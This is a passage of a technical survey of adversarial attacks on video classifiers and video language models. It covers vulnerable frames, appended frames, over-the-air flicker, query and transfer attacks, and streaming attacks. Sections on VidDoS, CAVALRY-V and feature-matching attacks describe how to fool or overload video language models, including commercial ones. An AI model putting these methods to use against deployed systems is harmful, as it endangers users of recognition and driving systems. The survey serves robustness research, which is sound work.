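Hwang and colleagues argue that the sparse attack did worse because it relies on propagation through a recurrent network. It still succeeded on most videos, presumably because it follows the gradient of the model it attacks. The comparison also puts it at a slight disadvantage, since it is hard to match perturbation sizes between an attack that penalises size and one that has a fixed cap.

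The more interesting finding concerns which frame to perturb. For I3D and SlowFast, some frames were far more vulnerable than others, and they came at regular intervals. In I3D these were frames 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31. The cause is in the first two layers:

1. The first layer slides a filter over the clip that covers five frames and moves two frames at a time.
2. The next layer keeps only every other result, so the filter positions that remain are four frames apart, centred on frames 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29.
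3. The filter doesn't weigh its five frames equally. Its average weights are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the fifth frame has almost 60% of the total.
4. The fifth frame is two frames after the centre, which gives frames 3, 7, 11 and so on.

A perturbation in one of these eight frames passes into the rest of the network at nearly full strength, while the same perturbation in a neighbouring frame mostly disappears. SlowFast is structured differently, but the effect is similar. One branch reads all 32 frames and the other reads every fourth, so eight frames enter both branches, and these eight were exactly the vulnerable ones.

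The third model, ir-CSN, doesn't skip frames in its first layers and had no such pattern. Attacking its least vulnerable frame alone still succeeded 75.4% of the time at ε = 16/255. Skipping frames therefore explains why some frames are more vulnerable than others, but not why perturbing a single frame is enough to fool a model.

Attackers can find the weakest frame position by adding plain random noise to one frame at a time; 100 clips were enough. They also don't need to know where the model's clip begins. Because the weak frames of I3D and SlowFast repeat every four frames, Hwang and colleagues perturbed four frames in every 32, chosen so that one of them always falls on a weak position. Universal perturbations computed from 1,000 videos and applied this way misled both models on more than 70% of new videos, but they needed a much larger budget, of 32/255 or more.

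Recurrent and convolutional models thus both have some frames that influence the answer more than others, though the weak frames differ between them. The recurrent model's uneven influence comes from its long-lasting state, and the convolutional model's comes from skipped frames and uneven weights. A definition of robustness that gives every frame the same perturbation budget doesn't account for these differences in influence.

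### Changing the label without touching the original frames

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, added a few new frames to the end of a clip, such as a black picture with the words "thanks for watching", and perturbed only those. In their example, a clip of a man doing a bench press kept its label when the plain closing frame was added, but was labelled "surfing" when that frame was perturbed.

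On UCF101, an attack with two perturbed frames at the end of a 28-frame input changed the label of 95% to 100% of the videos, depending on which of six models was attacked. The perturbation in these frames was 1.7 to 10 times smaller than in a comparison attack on the original frames. Chen and colleagues think this is because ending every video with the same frame makes the videos look more alike to the model and moves them closer to the boundary between labels, so a small perturbation is then enough to change the label.

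Making a model output a specific wrong label was harder. On one version of I3D, the attack succeeded for only 27.4% of UCF101 videos, compared with 84.6% for perturbations in the original frames. Three of the other models showed almost no difference.

This attack shows that a model can misclassify a clip even when all the original frames are intact, because the label depends on the whole clip. The usual pixel budget doesn't apply, because it compares each frame with its clean version and an added frame has none. The whole black picture would be enormous if counted as a perturbation, but viewers accept it because they expect videos to end that way.

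The experiment was easier than a real attack in two ways. Four of the six models classified fewer than 60% of UCF101 videos correctly before the attack, and labels that a model barely gets right are probably easy to change. The models also read only 28 frames from the start of a video, and the new frames were the last two of those 28. In a full-length upload, a closing frame can affect the result only if the model samples frames from the end of the file.

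### Flickering colour

Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2021), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, removed all spatial detail from the perturbation. Their attack shifts the colour of every pixel in a frame by the same amount, making the whole picture slightly redder, for example. The shift varies from frame to frame, and each frame's shift is described by three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The version of I3D that they attacked reads 90 frames at a time, so the attacker chooses 270 numbers, compared with about 13.5 million for a perturbation that changes each pixel separately.

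The attacker optimises these numbers jointly, with two penalties that make the flicker less visible. "Thickness" measures how large the shifts are, and "roughness" measures how abruptly they change:

$$\text{thickness}=\frac{1}{3T}\sum_t\|\delta_t\|_2^2$$

$$\text{roughness}=\frac{1}{3T}\sum_t\Big(\|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t\|_2^2+\|\delta_{t+1}-2\delta_t+\delta_{t-1}\|_2^2\Big)$$

The roughness penalty adds up how much the colour shift changes from each frame to the next and how much those changes themselves vary. The second term is large for sudden spikes. A colour shift that alternates between +2 and −2 has the same thickness as one that stays at +2 throughout, but only the alternating one is rough. Unlike the ℓ2,1 norm, roughness depends on the order of the frames. Pony and colleagues attacked one clip of a juggler twice, once with each penalty alone. The flicker made with the roughness penalty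 had shifts 2.5 times as large on average as the one made with the thickness penalty, but was still harder to notice.

A flicker computed separately for each video changed I3D's label every time, with an average shift of only 1% of the colour range. A single universal flicker for all videos needed much larger shifts. It succeeded on 26.2% of videos with shifts of up to 5% of the range, and on 93.0% with shifts of up to 20%, or 51 steps out of 255.

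Shuffling the universal flicker's values into a random order cut the success rate at the 20% limit from 93.0% to 42.0%. So more than half of the effect depends on the arrangement, and the rest comes from strong flicker of any kind. But the shuffling mixed the colour channels as well as the frames, so some of the loss may be due to the changed colours.

Because the perturbation is the same across the whole picture, an attacker can produce it with a lamp instead of editing the file. Pony and colleagues filmed a person in a room lit by a colour LED bulb that a computer controlled over Wi-Fi. They had to solve several practical problems:

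- A bulb can't give off negative light, so they set its normal brightness to about half of the maximum and varied it up and down from there.
- The bulb takes time to change colour, which made a smooth pattern necessary.
- The camera and the bulb respond differently to red, green and blue, so they calibrated one against the other.
- Nobody could know at which frame the model's clip would begin. They therefore trained the pattern with random shifts in time and played it in a loop. In digital tests, this lowered the success rate of the universal flicker from 93.0% to 83.1%.

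In one recording, the model labelled a person ironing as "drawing" while the lamp flickered. The label took time to change after the flicker started and to recover after it stopped, because the model's sliding window of 90 frames first had to fill with new footage.

For that recording, they had filmed the scene beforehand and computed the pattern from the clean footage. A universal pattern, computed without knowledge of the scene, also worked in the room but was plainly visible. Even the digital version may be easier to see than Pony and colleagues suggest. In a test by Hwang and colleagues, 15 viewers easily noticed the flicker. The same viewers reported a difference less often for the one-frame attack than for pairs of identical videos. The over-the-air results are example videos, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work in other rooms.

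### Video transformers and video language models

Most of these experiments used models that are no longer current, but the basic finding still holds for newer classifiers. In the benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues, I-FGSM had a high success rate against recent transformers as well as older convolutional models.

The weaker attacks in the benchmark distinguish between the models better. Averaged over all attacks, the success rate ranged from 49.5% for TAdaFormer, a transformer, to 76.9% for R(2+1)D, a convolutional network. Accuracy on clean videos was a poor predictor of robustness. UniFormerV2 was the most accurate model, at 86.7%, but attacks on it succeeded 68.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% for TSN, a much older and less accurate model.

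Plinskiy and colleagues conclude that robustness depends less on whether a model is convolutional or a transformer than on how it combines evidence from different frames. The two groups overlap almost completely, so the first part of this is convincing, but the role of combining frames is more of a guess because the models also differ in size, training and much else. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between TSM, which shifts some features between neighbouring frames, and a version with added layers that link all positions in the clip. Attacks succeeded on 54.9% of videos against plain TSM and 64.2% against the version with added layers. This fits the idea that more connections between frames help an attacker, but the comparison covers only one pair of models and 100 videos.

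The finding that a few frames are enough has carried over less well to video language models. *FMM-Attack* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used the ℓ2,1 penalty to attack Video-ChatGPT, an early example, and selected the frames with the most motion using a mask. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. Clean videos scored 3.20, and perturbing every frame lowered this to 1.64. Perturbing only a fifth of the frames lowered it to 2.75, a drop less than a third as large. The choice of frames made hardly any difference, as a random fifth gave 2.78 and a continuous run of frames gave 2.76. Video-ChatGPT averages features over the frames, which would explain both results, because no frame counts much more than another in an average.

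Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *VidDoS*, likewise argue that video language models dilute perturbations in single frames by skipping some frames and pooling the rest. Their attack puts the same small patch in a corner of every frame to make the model write far too much, which wastes computing power and delays the answer. On driving videos, one model's average answer grew from about 28 tokens to 334. Two older attacks designed for still images left the length almost unchanged, at 31 and 32.5 tokens. However, Tang and colleagues applied at least one of these to all the sampled frames, so dilution of single frames can't be the whole reason it failed. The patch can also take any colour, which makes it a much larger change than faint noise.

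Frame skipping is a more definite obstacle. A five-second clip at 30 frames per second has 150 frames, and a model that samples two per second reads only ten of them. Perturbing the other 140 has no effect. This is an extreme form of the uneven use of frames in I3D, and an attacker who doesn't know the sampling rate can easily perturb the wrong frames. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) gives this as a reason why perturbing only selected frames may fail against models that sample differently.

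An attacker who does know the sampling needs very little noise. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL, a video language model that reads frames in pairs, to make it describe a different video from the one it received, for example potato peeling instead of a film scene. The noise could change each colour value by at most one step (ε = 1/255). For 35.9% of 128 pairs of videos, the model named the new subject, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original subject was there. It confirmed the new subject for 70.3% of the pairs.

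The attack treats each pair of frames separately, adjusting the pixels until the features the language model receives from it resemble those from the matching pair in the other video. Zhang and colleagues compared this with a joint attack on all sampled frames, using a single loss on the model's written answer. Even with larger budgets, the joint attack left about half the videos in a mixed state, where the model confirmed the new subject but failed at least one of the other two questions. The separate attack left about a quarter in this state. The joint attack also got worse as the model sampled more frames, mainly because the model kept reporting the original subject.

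The two attacks also had different losses, so this doesn't show that joint optimisation is a mistake. A loss on the answer to one question gives the attacker no reason to remove the original subject from every frame, whereas matching features pair by pair replaces it throughout. A joint attack can also use a loss on features. For instance, *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) aims to break the smooth transitions that video models rely on, with a loss term that requires at least two frames because it compares each perturbed frame's features with those of the next.

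A budget of 1/255 is enough only if the attacker has the model's weights and the model samples exactly the perturbed frames. Zhang and colleagues fed the frames directly to the model and didn't test whether the perturbation survives video compression, which could well erase changes this small. Their attack and the one by Tang and colleagues both perturb every frame that the model reads, so neither attack shows whether perturbing one frame would be enough to mislead a current video language model.

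## Using motion and neighbouring frames to attack unseen models

An attacker without the target's weights has to query the target or transfer an attack from another model. Links between frames can help with both, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene and many of their pixels move together.

### Fewer queries through motion

To estimate a gradient from queries, an attacker adds random noise to the video and checks whether the model's score for the correct label rises or falls. Each check measures the slope in one direction. A 16-frame clip of 224 by 224 pixels has about 2.4 million colour values, and a random direction among so many is almost at right angles to the gradient (the cosine of the angle is typically about 0.0006). Most queries therefore provide little information about the gradient, and a better choice of noise can reduce the number needed by thousands.

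Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Motion-Excited Sampler*, used the video's own motion to shape the noise. Their attack repeats these steps:

1. Take a motion map, which records how far each pixel has moved horizontally and vertically. Compressed video files already contain this information for blocks of pixels.
2. Draw a picture of ordinary random noise.
3. Build a new noise picture r by using the motion map to look up values in the first. A pixel that moved by (4, 5) gets the value at position (4, 5), so all pixels with the same movement get the same value.
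4. Query the model twice to improve the current estimate $\hat g$ of the gradient, and change the video by a small step that should lower the score.
5. Query the model once more to see whether the label has changed.

If s is the model's score for the correct label, η a step size, and b and c small constants, the update in step 4 is

$$\hat g \leftarrow \hat g + \eta\,\frac{s\big(x+c(\hat g+b\,r)\big)-s\big(x+c(\hat g-b\,r)\big)}{b\,c}\;r$$

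If moving along r raises the score, the fraction is positive and the attack adds some of r to the estimate. Otherwise, the attack subtracts some of r.

Zhang and colleagues compared this noise with two simpler kinds, separate noise for each frame and a single noise image copied to all frames. The table gives the average number of queries, with the success rate in brackets. The noise budget was 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. A failed attack counted as 60,000 queries, the maximum allowed.

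| Target model and videos | Separate noise per frame | One noise for all frames | Motion-guided noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, Kinetics-400 | 11,416 (95%) | 8,258 (96%) | 3,089 (100%) |
| TSN2D, Kinetics-400 | 15,966 (90%) | 8,392 (96%) | 2,494 (100%) |
| I3D, UCF101 | 15,798 (90%) | 22,908 (93%) | 6,876 (100%) |
| TSN2D, UCF101 | 30,337 (70%) | 16,620 (90%) | 8,399 (100%) |

Copying one noise image to all frames took fewer queries than using separate noise for each frame in three of the four cases, presumably because the gradients of neighbouring frames are similar. Motion-guided noise needed 56% to 84% fewer queries than separate noise. The test was small, with about 80 videos from Kinetics-400 and 30 from UCF101, but the differences are large.

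This noise probably doesn't work by disrupting how the model processes motion, because TSN2D doesn't process motion. It processes each frame separately and averages the results. A larger comparison on four datasets tested the motion-guided attack against an image attack extended to video, and the saving was greater for TSN2D than for I3D on all four.

A likelier explanation is that motion-guided noise has the same value across whole regions, so the attack has far fewer directions to search. Two details are consistent with this. In seven of eight comparisons, motion maps made of 16-by-16 blocks worked better than optical flow, which estimates the movement of each pixel individually. The attack also picks its motion maps at random from the whole video, so a map often comes from a different frame than the one whose noise it shapes.

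Zhang and colleagues argue instead that the real pattern of movement is what matters. They made fake motion maps that kept the moving areas in place but replaced the movements with random numbers or a steadily rising sequence. Against I3D on Kinetics-400, attacks using these maps needed 10,250 and 8,610 queries respectively, compared with 3,089 using the real maps. However, both fake maps gave neighbouring pixels different values, so they broke up the regions as well as the motion. Noise in random blocks, unrelated to motion, would have been a better control.

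Even the lowest average in the table, 2,494 queries, is about 830 rounds of three queries each. That is roughly four times as many rounds as the benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues allows. A transfer attack avoids this problem.

### From image models to video models

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, attacked video models using only image classifiers, which are cheaper to train and easier to obtain. Their attack, I2V (image to video), works on features, the numbers that a middle layer of the network computes from its input. If φ(x) stands for the features of frame x, I2V perturbs each frame to minimise

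$$\cos\big(\varphi(x_t+\delta_t),\ \varphi(x_t)\big)$$

A cosine of 1 means the perturbed and clean features point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The attack needs no labels. It transfers because image and video models compute fairly similar features in these layers, so a perturbation that changes one model's features tends to change the other's.

With a budget of 16/255 and four image models combined, I2V changed the label of 77.88% of Kinetics-400 videos and 65.68% of UCF101 videos, averaged over six video models. All six were built on 3D versions of the ResNet image network. Of the four image models, ResNet-101 alone had 75% success on Kinetics-400, compared with 54% to 58% for each of the others, so some of the transfer probably comes from the similar architecture.

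I2V treats a video as an unordered set of pictures. If the frames were shuffled, the attack would compute the same perturbations in the new order. Kim, Son and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, added a loss that links neighbouring frames. They computed a universal perturbation of 32 patterns, one per frame, which repeats if the video is longer. They trained it on still photographs, with copies of one photograph, each carrying a different pattern, standing in for a video. For pattern n, the attack minimises the sum of two losses:

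$$L_{\text{adv}}=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\cos\big(\varphi(x+\eta_k),\ \varphi(x+\delta_n)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{temp}}=\sum_{j\in\{-2,-1,1,2\}}\cos\big(\varphi(x+\delta_n),\ \varphi(x+\delta_{n+j})\big)$$

The adversarial loss, $L_{\text{adv}}$, is similar to I2V's. It adds random noise $\eta_k$ to the clean photograph so that the pattern doesn't fit the training photographs too closely. The temporal loss, $L_{\text{temp}}$, makes each frame's features differ from those of the two frames before it and the two after it.

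For example, suppose a clean scene has features (1, 0, 0) in every frame. An attack could bring the I2V loss to zero by changing the features to (0, 1, 0) in every frame, which would give the model wrong but steady content. The temporal loss would be high, because neighbouring frames still have a cosine similarity of 1. To lower it, the attack has to give the next frame different features, such as (0, 0, 1), so that the content is wrong and also keeps changing.

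With ResNet-101 as the image model, this raised the average success rate on Kinetics-400 from 65.9%, for a universal version of I2V, to 79.3%, and on UCF101 from 30.5% to 52.0%. The Kinetics figures may overstate both attacks, since the success rate counts misclassified videos and the models misclassified 28.6% of the videos even without an attack. Those errors are less likely to explain the gap between the two attacks.

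The random noise also helped, so the temporal loss may not account for the whole gain. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues compared versions that needed the same amount of computation. Four noise terms and two neighbour terms worked significantly better than six noise terms, which is good evidence that the temporal loss helps beyond the noise. The attack also kept most of its strength with only two patterns alternating throughout the video, and shifting the patterns by up to eight frames made almost no difference. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know where the model's clip begins.

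In *Global-Local Characteristic Excited Cross-Modal Attacks from Images to Videos*, also from 2023, Wang, Guo and Wang tested this more directly. They added a similar loss for neighbouring frames to ordinary I2V, which computes a new perturbation for each video, and changed nothing else. Averaged over four image models, the success rate rose by about 3 percentage points on UCF101 and 1 point on Kinetics-400. The largest gain was 6.1 points, and the rate fell slightly in one case, SqueezeNet on Kinetics-400. The loss also needed a small weight, since a weight ten times as large removed the benefit in a test with VGG-16.

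Wang and colleagues suggest that the loss failed with SqueezeNet because its similarity scores for neighbouring frames differ from those of video models. But by their own measure, AlexNet's scores matched the video model's even less closely (a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.93 for SqueezeNet), and the loss helped with AlexNet on both datasets. A change of 0.6 points may be due to chance.

The temporal loss may help universal perturbations more because they can't adapt to each video's content. Making the features jump from frame to frame is harmful whatever the video shows.

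### Attacks through video foundation models

Many newer systems start from a published video foundation model, a large network trained on general footage, and adapt it to a particular task. *From Pretrain to Pain* investigated whether an attacker could compute a perturbation on the public model and use it against systems built on it, without knowing their task. The budget was 8/255. The attack maximises the sum of three losses:

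- The distance between the clean and perturbed features.
- A contrastive loss, which compares each clean frame with the perturbed versions of many frames. Maximising it makes a perturbed frame resemble its own clean version less than it resembles other frames.
- A temporal consistency loss, which makes the features of neighbouring perturbed frames differ. With $z_t$ for the features of perturbed frame t, it is

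$$L_{\text{TC}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(1-\cos(z_t,z_{t+1})\big)$$

The experiments covered 24 tasks, including temporal action detection, in which a model finds when actions begin and end in a long video. AdaTAD, a leading detector, scored 53.2 out of 100 on clean videos from the THUMOS14 dataset. A standard gradient attack with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, lowered the score to 19.2, and adding the two new losses lowered it to 4.1.

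The next table shows how much each loss contributed. It gives the average score of four detectors, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Losses used | I-FGSM | Gradient attack with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | 10.98 | 9.93 |
| Feature distance and temporal | 9.90 | 9.07 |
| Feature distance and contrastive | 4.00 | 1.42 |
| All three | 3.32 | 1.23 |

The temporal loss lowered the score by only 0.2 to 1.1 points, while the contrastive loss lowered it by about 7 or 8. In repeated runs on part of the dataset, the full attack with momentum had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so the smallest reductions from the temporal loss could be due to chance. The contrastive loss also uses other frames, but it ignores their order. It worked better when comparing individual frames than whole videos.

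The other 23 tasks were various kinds of question about video. On 20 of them, the attack reversed 42.1% of Video-LLaVA's correct answers, compared with 29.5% for the best older attack. The gap was much smaller against LLaVA-NeXT on the same 20 tasks, where the rates were 52.8% and 51.5%. On action recognition, perturbations computed on the public encoder SigLIP with double the budget reversed 48.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's.

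### A generator with no temporal loss

*CAVALRY-V*, from July 2025, took a different approach to video language models. It trains a generator, a network G that turns each frame into a perturbation in a single pass, so the attacker doesn't have to run many rounds of optimisation for every new video. During training, G learns to maximise

$$-\lambda_1\log p\big(A\mid X+G(X),\,Q\big)+\lambda_2\big\|E(X+G(X))-E(X)\big\|_2^2+\lambda_3\big\|F(X+G(X))-F(X)\big\|_2^2$$

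Here Q is a question about video X, A is the correct answer, and p is the probability a language model gives to A. E is the model's visual encoder. F is a separate network that had adversarial training. This training tends to make features vary more smoothly with the input and may help the attack transfer. The constants λ weight each part.

The generator trained first on captioned images for 1.4 million steps, then on images with questions and answers, and finally on video. Each video batch contained frames from one video, all with the same question and answer. The loss has no term that compares consecutive frames. Instead, the generator is meant to learn to produce consistent perturbations from seeing related frames together. Some consistency would arise anyway, since a network usually gives similar outputs for nearly identical frames.

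The attacker's own model was a small version of InternVL-2.5, and the perturbation budget was 16/255. On a benchmark of videos lasting 30 seconds to 6 minutes, the attack outperformed the best older method by 22.8% on average. The seven targets included the commercial models GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0.

The corresponding gain on still images was 34.4%. Links between frames can't explain this gain, so most of the attack's strength may come from the large-scale training and from targeting the answer and the visual features together. The two benchmarks differ, so the exact gap between the gains isn't very informative.

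### Motion in driving videos

Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, attacked models that describe driving scenes. Their attack has two stages, which follow some preparation:

1. Two language models write captions for the video, and a third model picks the 60 frames that best match them.
2. In the spatial stage, an object detector finds cars, pedestrians and other objects in these frames. The attack perturbs only the areas around them, to make the frames match the captions less well.
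3. In the temporal stage, the attack adds further perturbations where the detected object areas change between consecutive frames. One loss separates the video's features from those of its captions, and another lowers the similarity of neighbouring frames.

The table gives the percentage of videos for which the model's description changed enough to count as a success:

| Target model | BDD100K, spatial stage only | BDD100K, both stages | nuScenes, spatial stage only | nuScenes, both stages |
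|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6 | 71.0 | 57.6 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45.0 | 84.2 | 64.7 | 96.5 |
| Dolphins | 46.9 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 47.1 |

Bin Jahlan and colleagues attribute the increases to the disruption of temporal coherence. But the temporal stage also adds 20 rounds of optimisation, a caption loss and a second model for computing the perturbation. It also alters the frames more. On BDD100K, their similarity to the originals fell from 0.93 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 means identical. An attack with these additions but without the loss on neighbouring frames might have done almost as well.

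The spatial stage is also a weak baseline in one case. Against Video-LLaVA, ordinary PGD without object masks succeeded on 47.2% of the BDD100K videos, so the full attack improved on it by 24 points, compared with 38 over the spatial stage. The temporal stage brought no gain on BDD100K against Dolphins, a model adapted to driving, which Bin Jahlan and colleagues take as a sign that specialised models may be more robust.

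The measure of success is lenient because it counts an attack as successful whenever the descriptions before and after it have a word overlap below 0.5, even if both are correct. In one example, Dolphins first described a car that drove forward and then stopped, and after the attack described a car driving forward. Omitting the stop could matter, but other low scores may reflect only different wording. Comparing two differently worded descriptions of the same clean video would show how much wording alone lowers the score.

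### What has to be consistent

CAVALRY-V is designed to increase consistency between frames, while several of the other attacks are designed to break it, yet all of them reportedly transfer well. These goals seem contradictory because "consistency" can refer to the features a model computes, the perturbation itself, or the gradient direction the attacker follows.

The attacks that break consistency do so by making neighbouring features in the model differ. Kim's equal-computation test gives the clearest evidence that this helps. The tests by Wang and colleagues and in *From Pretrain to Pain* also mostly favour it, but show gains of a few points at most. The method therefore seems to be a useful addition to an attack that already works, but a poor explanation of why that attack works.

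In CAVALRY-V, consistency refers to the perturbation, and an attack can't always keep the perturbation consistent while making the features inconsistent. In a still shot, neighbouring frames are almost identical, so adding the same perturbation to each gives the model almost identical inputs and produces almost identical features. To make the features differ, the attacker has to change the perturbation from frame to frame. When objects move, a perturbation can instead be consistent by moving with them, and flow-consistency metrics measure this kind of consistency.

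A perturbation that stays consistent across frames flickers less and still works if the model skips frames. If a perturbation alternates between two patterns, a model that reads only every second frame receives just one of them, and the change between frames disappears. CAVALRY-V's 22.8% gain measures the whole attack, so it doesn't show that consistency makes a perturbation transfer better.

Consistency of the gradient direction concerns how the attacker searches. Besides the loss on neighbouring frames, Wang and colleagues tested an attack that blends pairs of frames. It averages two frames, and also their perturbations, and minimises

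$$\cos\Big(\varphi\big(\tfrac{x_i+x_j}{2}+\tfrac{\delta_i+\delta_j}{2}\big),\ \varphi\big(\tfrac{x_i+x_j}{2}\big)\Big)$$

$\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ enter this formula in the same way, so it gives both the same gradient. The gradient of a single frame probably reflects some quirks of that frame and of the attacker's model, and combining two frames should weaken the effect of those quirks. Query attacks that copy one noise picture to all frames rely on a similar idea.

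The table shows average success rates on Kinetics-400 against six video models:

| Image model | I2V | With dissimilar neighbours | With blended frames | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57.8% | 58.8% | 59.3% | 62.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 75.8% | 77.6% | 78.6% | 79.6% |
| SqueezeNet | 55.4% | 54.8% | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| VGG-16 | 56.4% | 58.8% | 66.0% | 70.0% |

Blending helped with every image model on both UCF101 and Kinetics-400, and it helped more than dissimilarity in six of the eight cases. Combining the two worked best in all eight. An attacker can therefore share gradients between frames and still push the features of neighbouring frames apart. The frames influence each other's updates, but their perturbations can still differ because each frame belongs to different pairs and has its own term in the dissimilarity loss.

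## Attacks that see only past frames

An attacker on a live stream can't change past frames or see future ones, and computing a perturbation takes time. At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, so a perturbation that takes 100 milliseconds to compute is ready three frames late.

How strict these limits are depends on where the attacker intervenes. An attacker who intercepts the video between the camera and the model can briefly hold each frame, compute a perturbation for it, and pass it on. But shining a lamp at the scene, or playing noise into a room to confuse a speech recogniser, requires the attacker to choose the perturbation before the frame or sound it alters is recorded.

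### Acting before the data arrive

Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, gave a formula for the stricter case. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the frames (or any other series of inputs) and d is the delay, the perturbation at time t is

$$r_t=\begin{cases} g(x_1,\dots,x_{t-d-1}) & \text{if } t>d+1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where g is the attacker's rule. With a delay of three frames, the perturbation for frame 20 can depend only on frames 1 to 16, and the first four frames stay clean.

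An attacker who sees only past frames must trade off observing against acting, because waiting reveals more of the input but leaves less of it to perturb. Gong and colleagues perturb the input throughout and improve their guess as the data come in.

Seeing past frames helps an attacker only if they carry information about later ones. Suppose $x_1$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and $x_2 = 0.6\,x_1$. The model makes a mistake if the second input it receives is above 1 or below −1. The attacker can change $x_2$ by at most 0.5 and must choose the change before seeing $x_2$. Always adding 0.5 succeeds half the time, because it turns 0.6 into 1.1 but −0.6 into only −0.1. Always subtracting 0.5 also succeeds half the time. An attacker who sees $x_1$ can add 0.5 when it is +1 and subtract 0.5 when it is −1, which always succeeds.

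If $x_2$ had the same sign as $x_1$ only 80% of the time, an attacker who read $x_1$ would succeed 80% of the time. If the attacker's computer were one step slower, $x_1$ would arrive too late to use, and the success rate would fall back to 50%. How much past frames help the attacker therefore depends on how predictable the stream is and how fast the attacker's computer is.

Learning a good rule g is hard because the attacker finds out only at the end of an input whether the attack worked. Gong and colleagues got around this through imitation. They ran an ordinary attack, which they call the expert, on more than 20,000 complete recordings and collected its solutions. Then they trained a recurrent network to predict these solutions from the part of each recording received so far.

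They tested the attack on speech rather than video. The target model recognised ten spoken commands, such as "yes" and "stop", in one-second recordings. The attacker could add five bursts of noise, each lasting 0.01 seconds, and had to choose when to add them. The attacker's network updated its estimates every 0.01 seconds and added each burst as soon as its predicted time arrived. At best, this changed the model's answer for 43.5% of recordings, compared with 90.5% for the expert. The best rate was 42.2% on recordings that were not used to train either the speech model or the attack.

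The timing of the bursts suggests that the gap between 43.5% and 90.5% comes more from imperfect imitation of the expert than from not knowing the future. On average, the network's bursts came 0.1135 seconds away from the expert's. When the network heard the complete recording before predicting the times, it was still off by 0.1091 seconds, so nearly all of the timing error came from imperfect imitation. The network could not match the expert exactly, partly because the expert used a random search, which can give different answers for the same recording, and no network can predict that variation. The noise was audible, and Gong and colleagues added it to the files digitally instead of playing it in a room.

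### Forecasting what comes next

An attack can use the past more directly by forecasting the coming input and preparing a perturbation for the forecast. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) does this for continuous speech. It transcribes the first one to four seconds of a recording, and a language model predicts the next words. A generator network then uses the sound and the text to produce noise for a three-second stretch that follows. The noise has at most one hundredth of the energy of the speech in that stretch.

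The speech recogniser normally got about 2% of words wrong. The attack raised this to 35.6% in its best setting, compared with 12.2% for an earlier streaming attack that Xie and colleagues rebuilt. The next table shows their results averaged over the four listening times. The delay is the gap between the end of listening and the start of the noise.

| What the attacker uses | Words wrong, no delay | Delay of 0.5 s | Delay of 1 s |
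|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (universal noise) | 13.8% | 13.9% | 12.2% |
| The sound so far | 15.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| The sound so far and forecast words | 27.9% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| The sound so far and the true next words | 17.9% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| The complete recording (PGD) | 14.2% | 13.6% | 12.8% |

The bottom row probably means that this version of PGD was far from the best attack available to someone with the whole recording. Having the whole recording can't be a handicap, since the attacker could ignore the later part.

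The true next words also helped less than the forecast when there was no delay. A forecast can't contain more information about the next words than the words themselves, so something besides foresight must explain much of the gain. Xie and colleagues accept that the forecast doesn't have to be right to help.

The attack took 0.6 seconds on average to produce the noise, so the columns with a delay are the realistic ones. In those columns, adding the forecast raised the error rate by only 2 or 3 percentage points over using the sound alone, compared with 12 points without a delay. After one second of listening and half a second of delay, the forecast even weakened the attack, with an error rate of 16.3% compared with 19.6% for the sound alone. No one seems to have run a similar test on video that varies the delay and what the attacker knows.

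### Reusing the last frame's perturbation

SPARK, the 2019 attack on trackers by Guo and colleagues, works under the milder conditions, in which the attacker holds the present frame while computing. To pull the tracker along a chosen path, it does the following for each frame $X_t$:

1. Add the perturbation from the previous frame, $E_{t-1}$, to the part of $X_t$ that the tracker will search.
2. Run the tracker's network on the result. The loss f is the score of the box that the tracker would choose on the clean frame, minus the best score of any box centred on the attacker's chosen position. The attack succeeds once f is below zero.
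3. Take two gradient steps to find an increment $\epsilon_t$ that lowers the loss, and set $E_t = E_{t-1} + \epsilon_t$.
4. Pass the perturbed frame to the tracker and note the position it predicts, which step 1 needs for the next frame.
5. Every 30 frames, discard the accumulated perturbation and start again with ten gradient steps.

With $t_0$ for the frame of the last restart, the quantity that step 3 minimises is

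$$f\big(X_t+E_{t-1}+\epsilon_t\big)+\lambda\,\big\|(\epsilon_{t_0},\dots,\epsilon_t)\big\|_{2,1}$$

SPARK applies its penalty to the increments, using the ℓ2,1 norm that Wei and colleagues had used to leave most frames unperturbed. The penalty therefore favours keeping the previous frame's perturbation unless a change lowers the loss.

A cycle of 30 frames takes 10 + 29 × 2 = 68 gradient steps, which roughly matches the reported average of 2.25 per frame. SPARK kept the SiamRPN-AlexNet tracker on the chosen path in 78.9% of frames, while the best attack that took ten fresh steps on every frame reached 69.6%. SPARK also changed each colour value less, by an average of 1.04 on a scale of 0 to 255, compared with 5.88.

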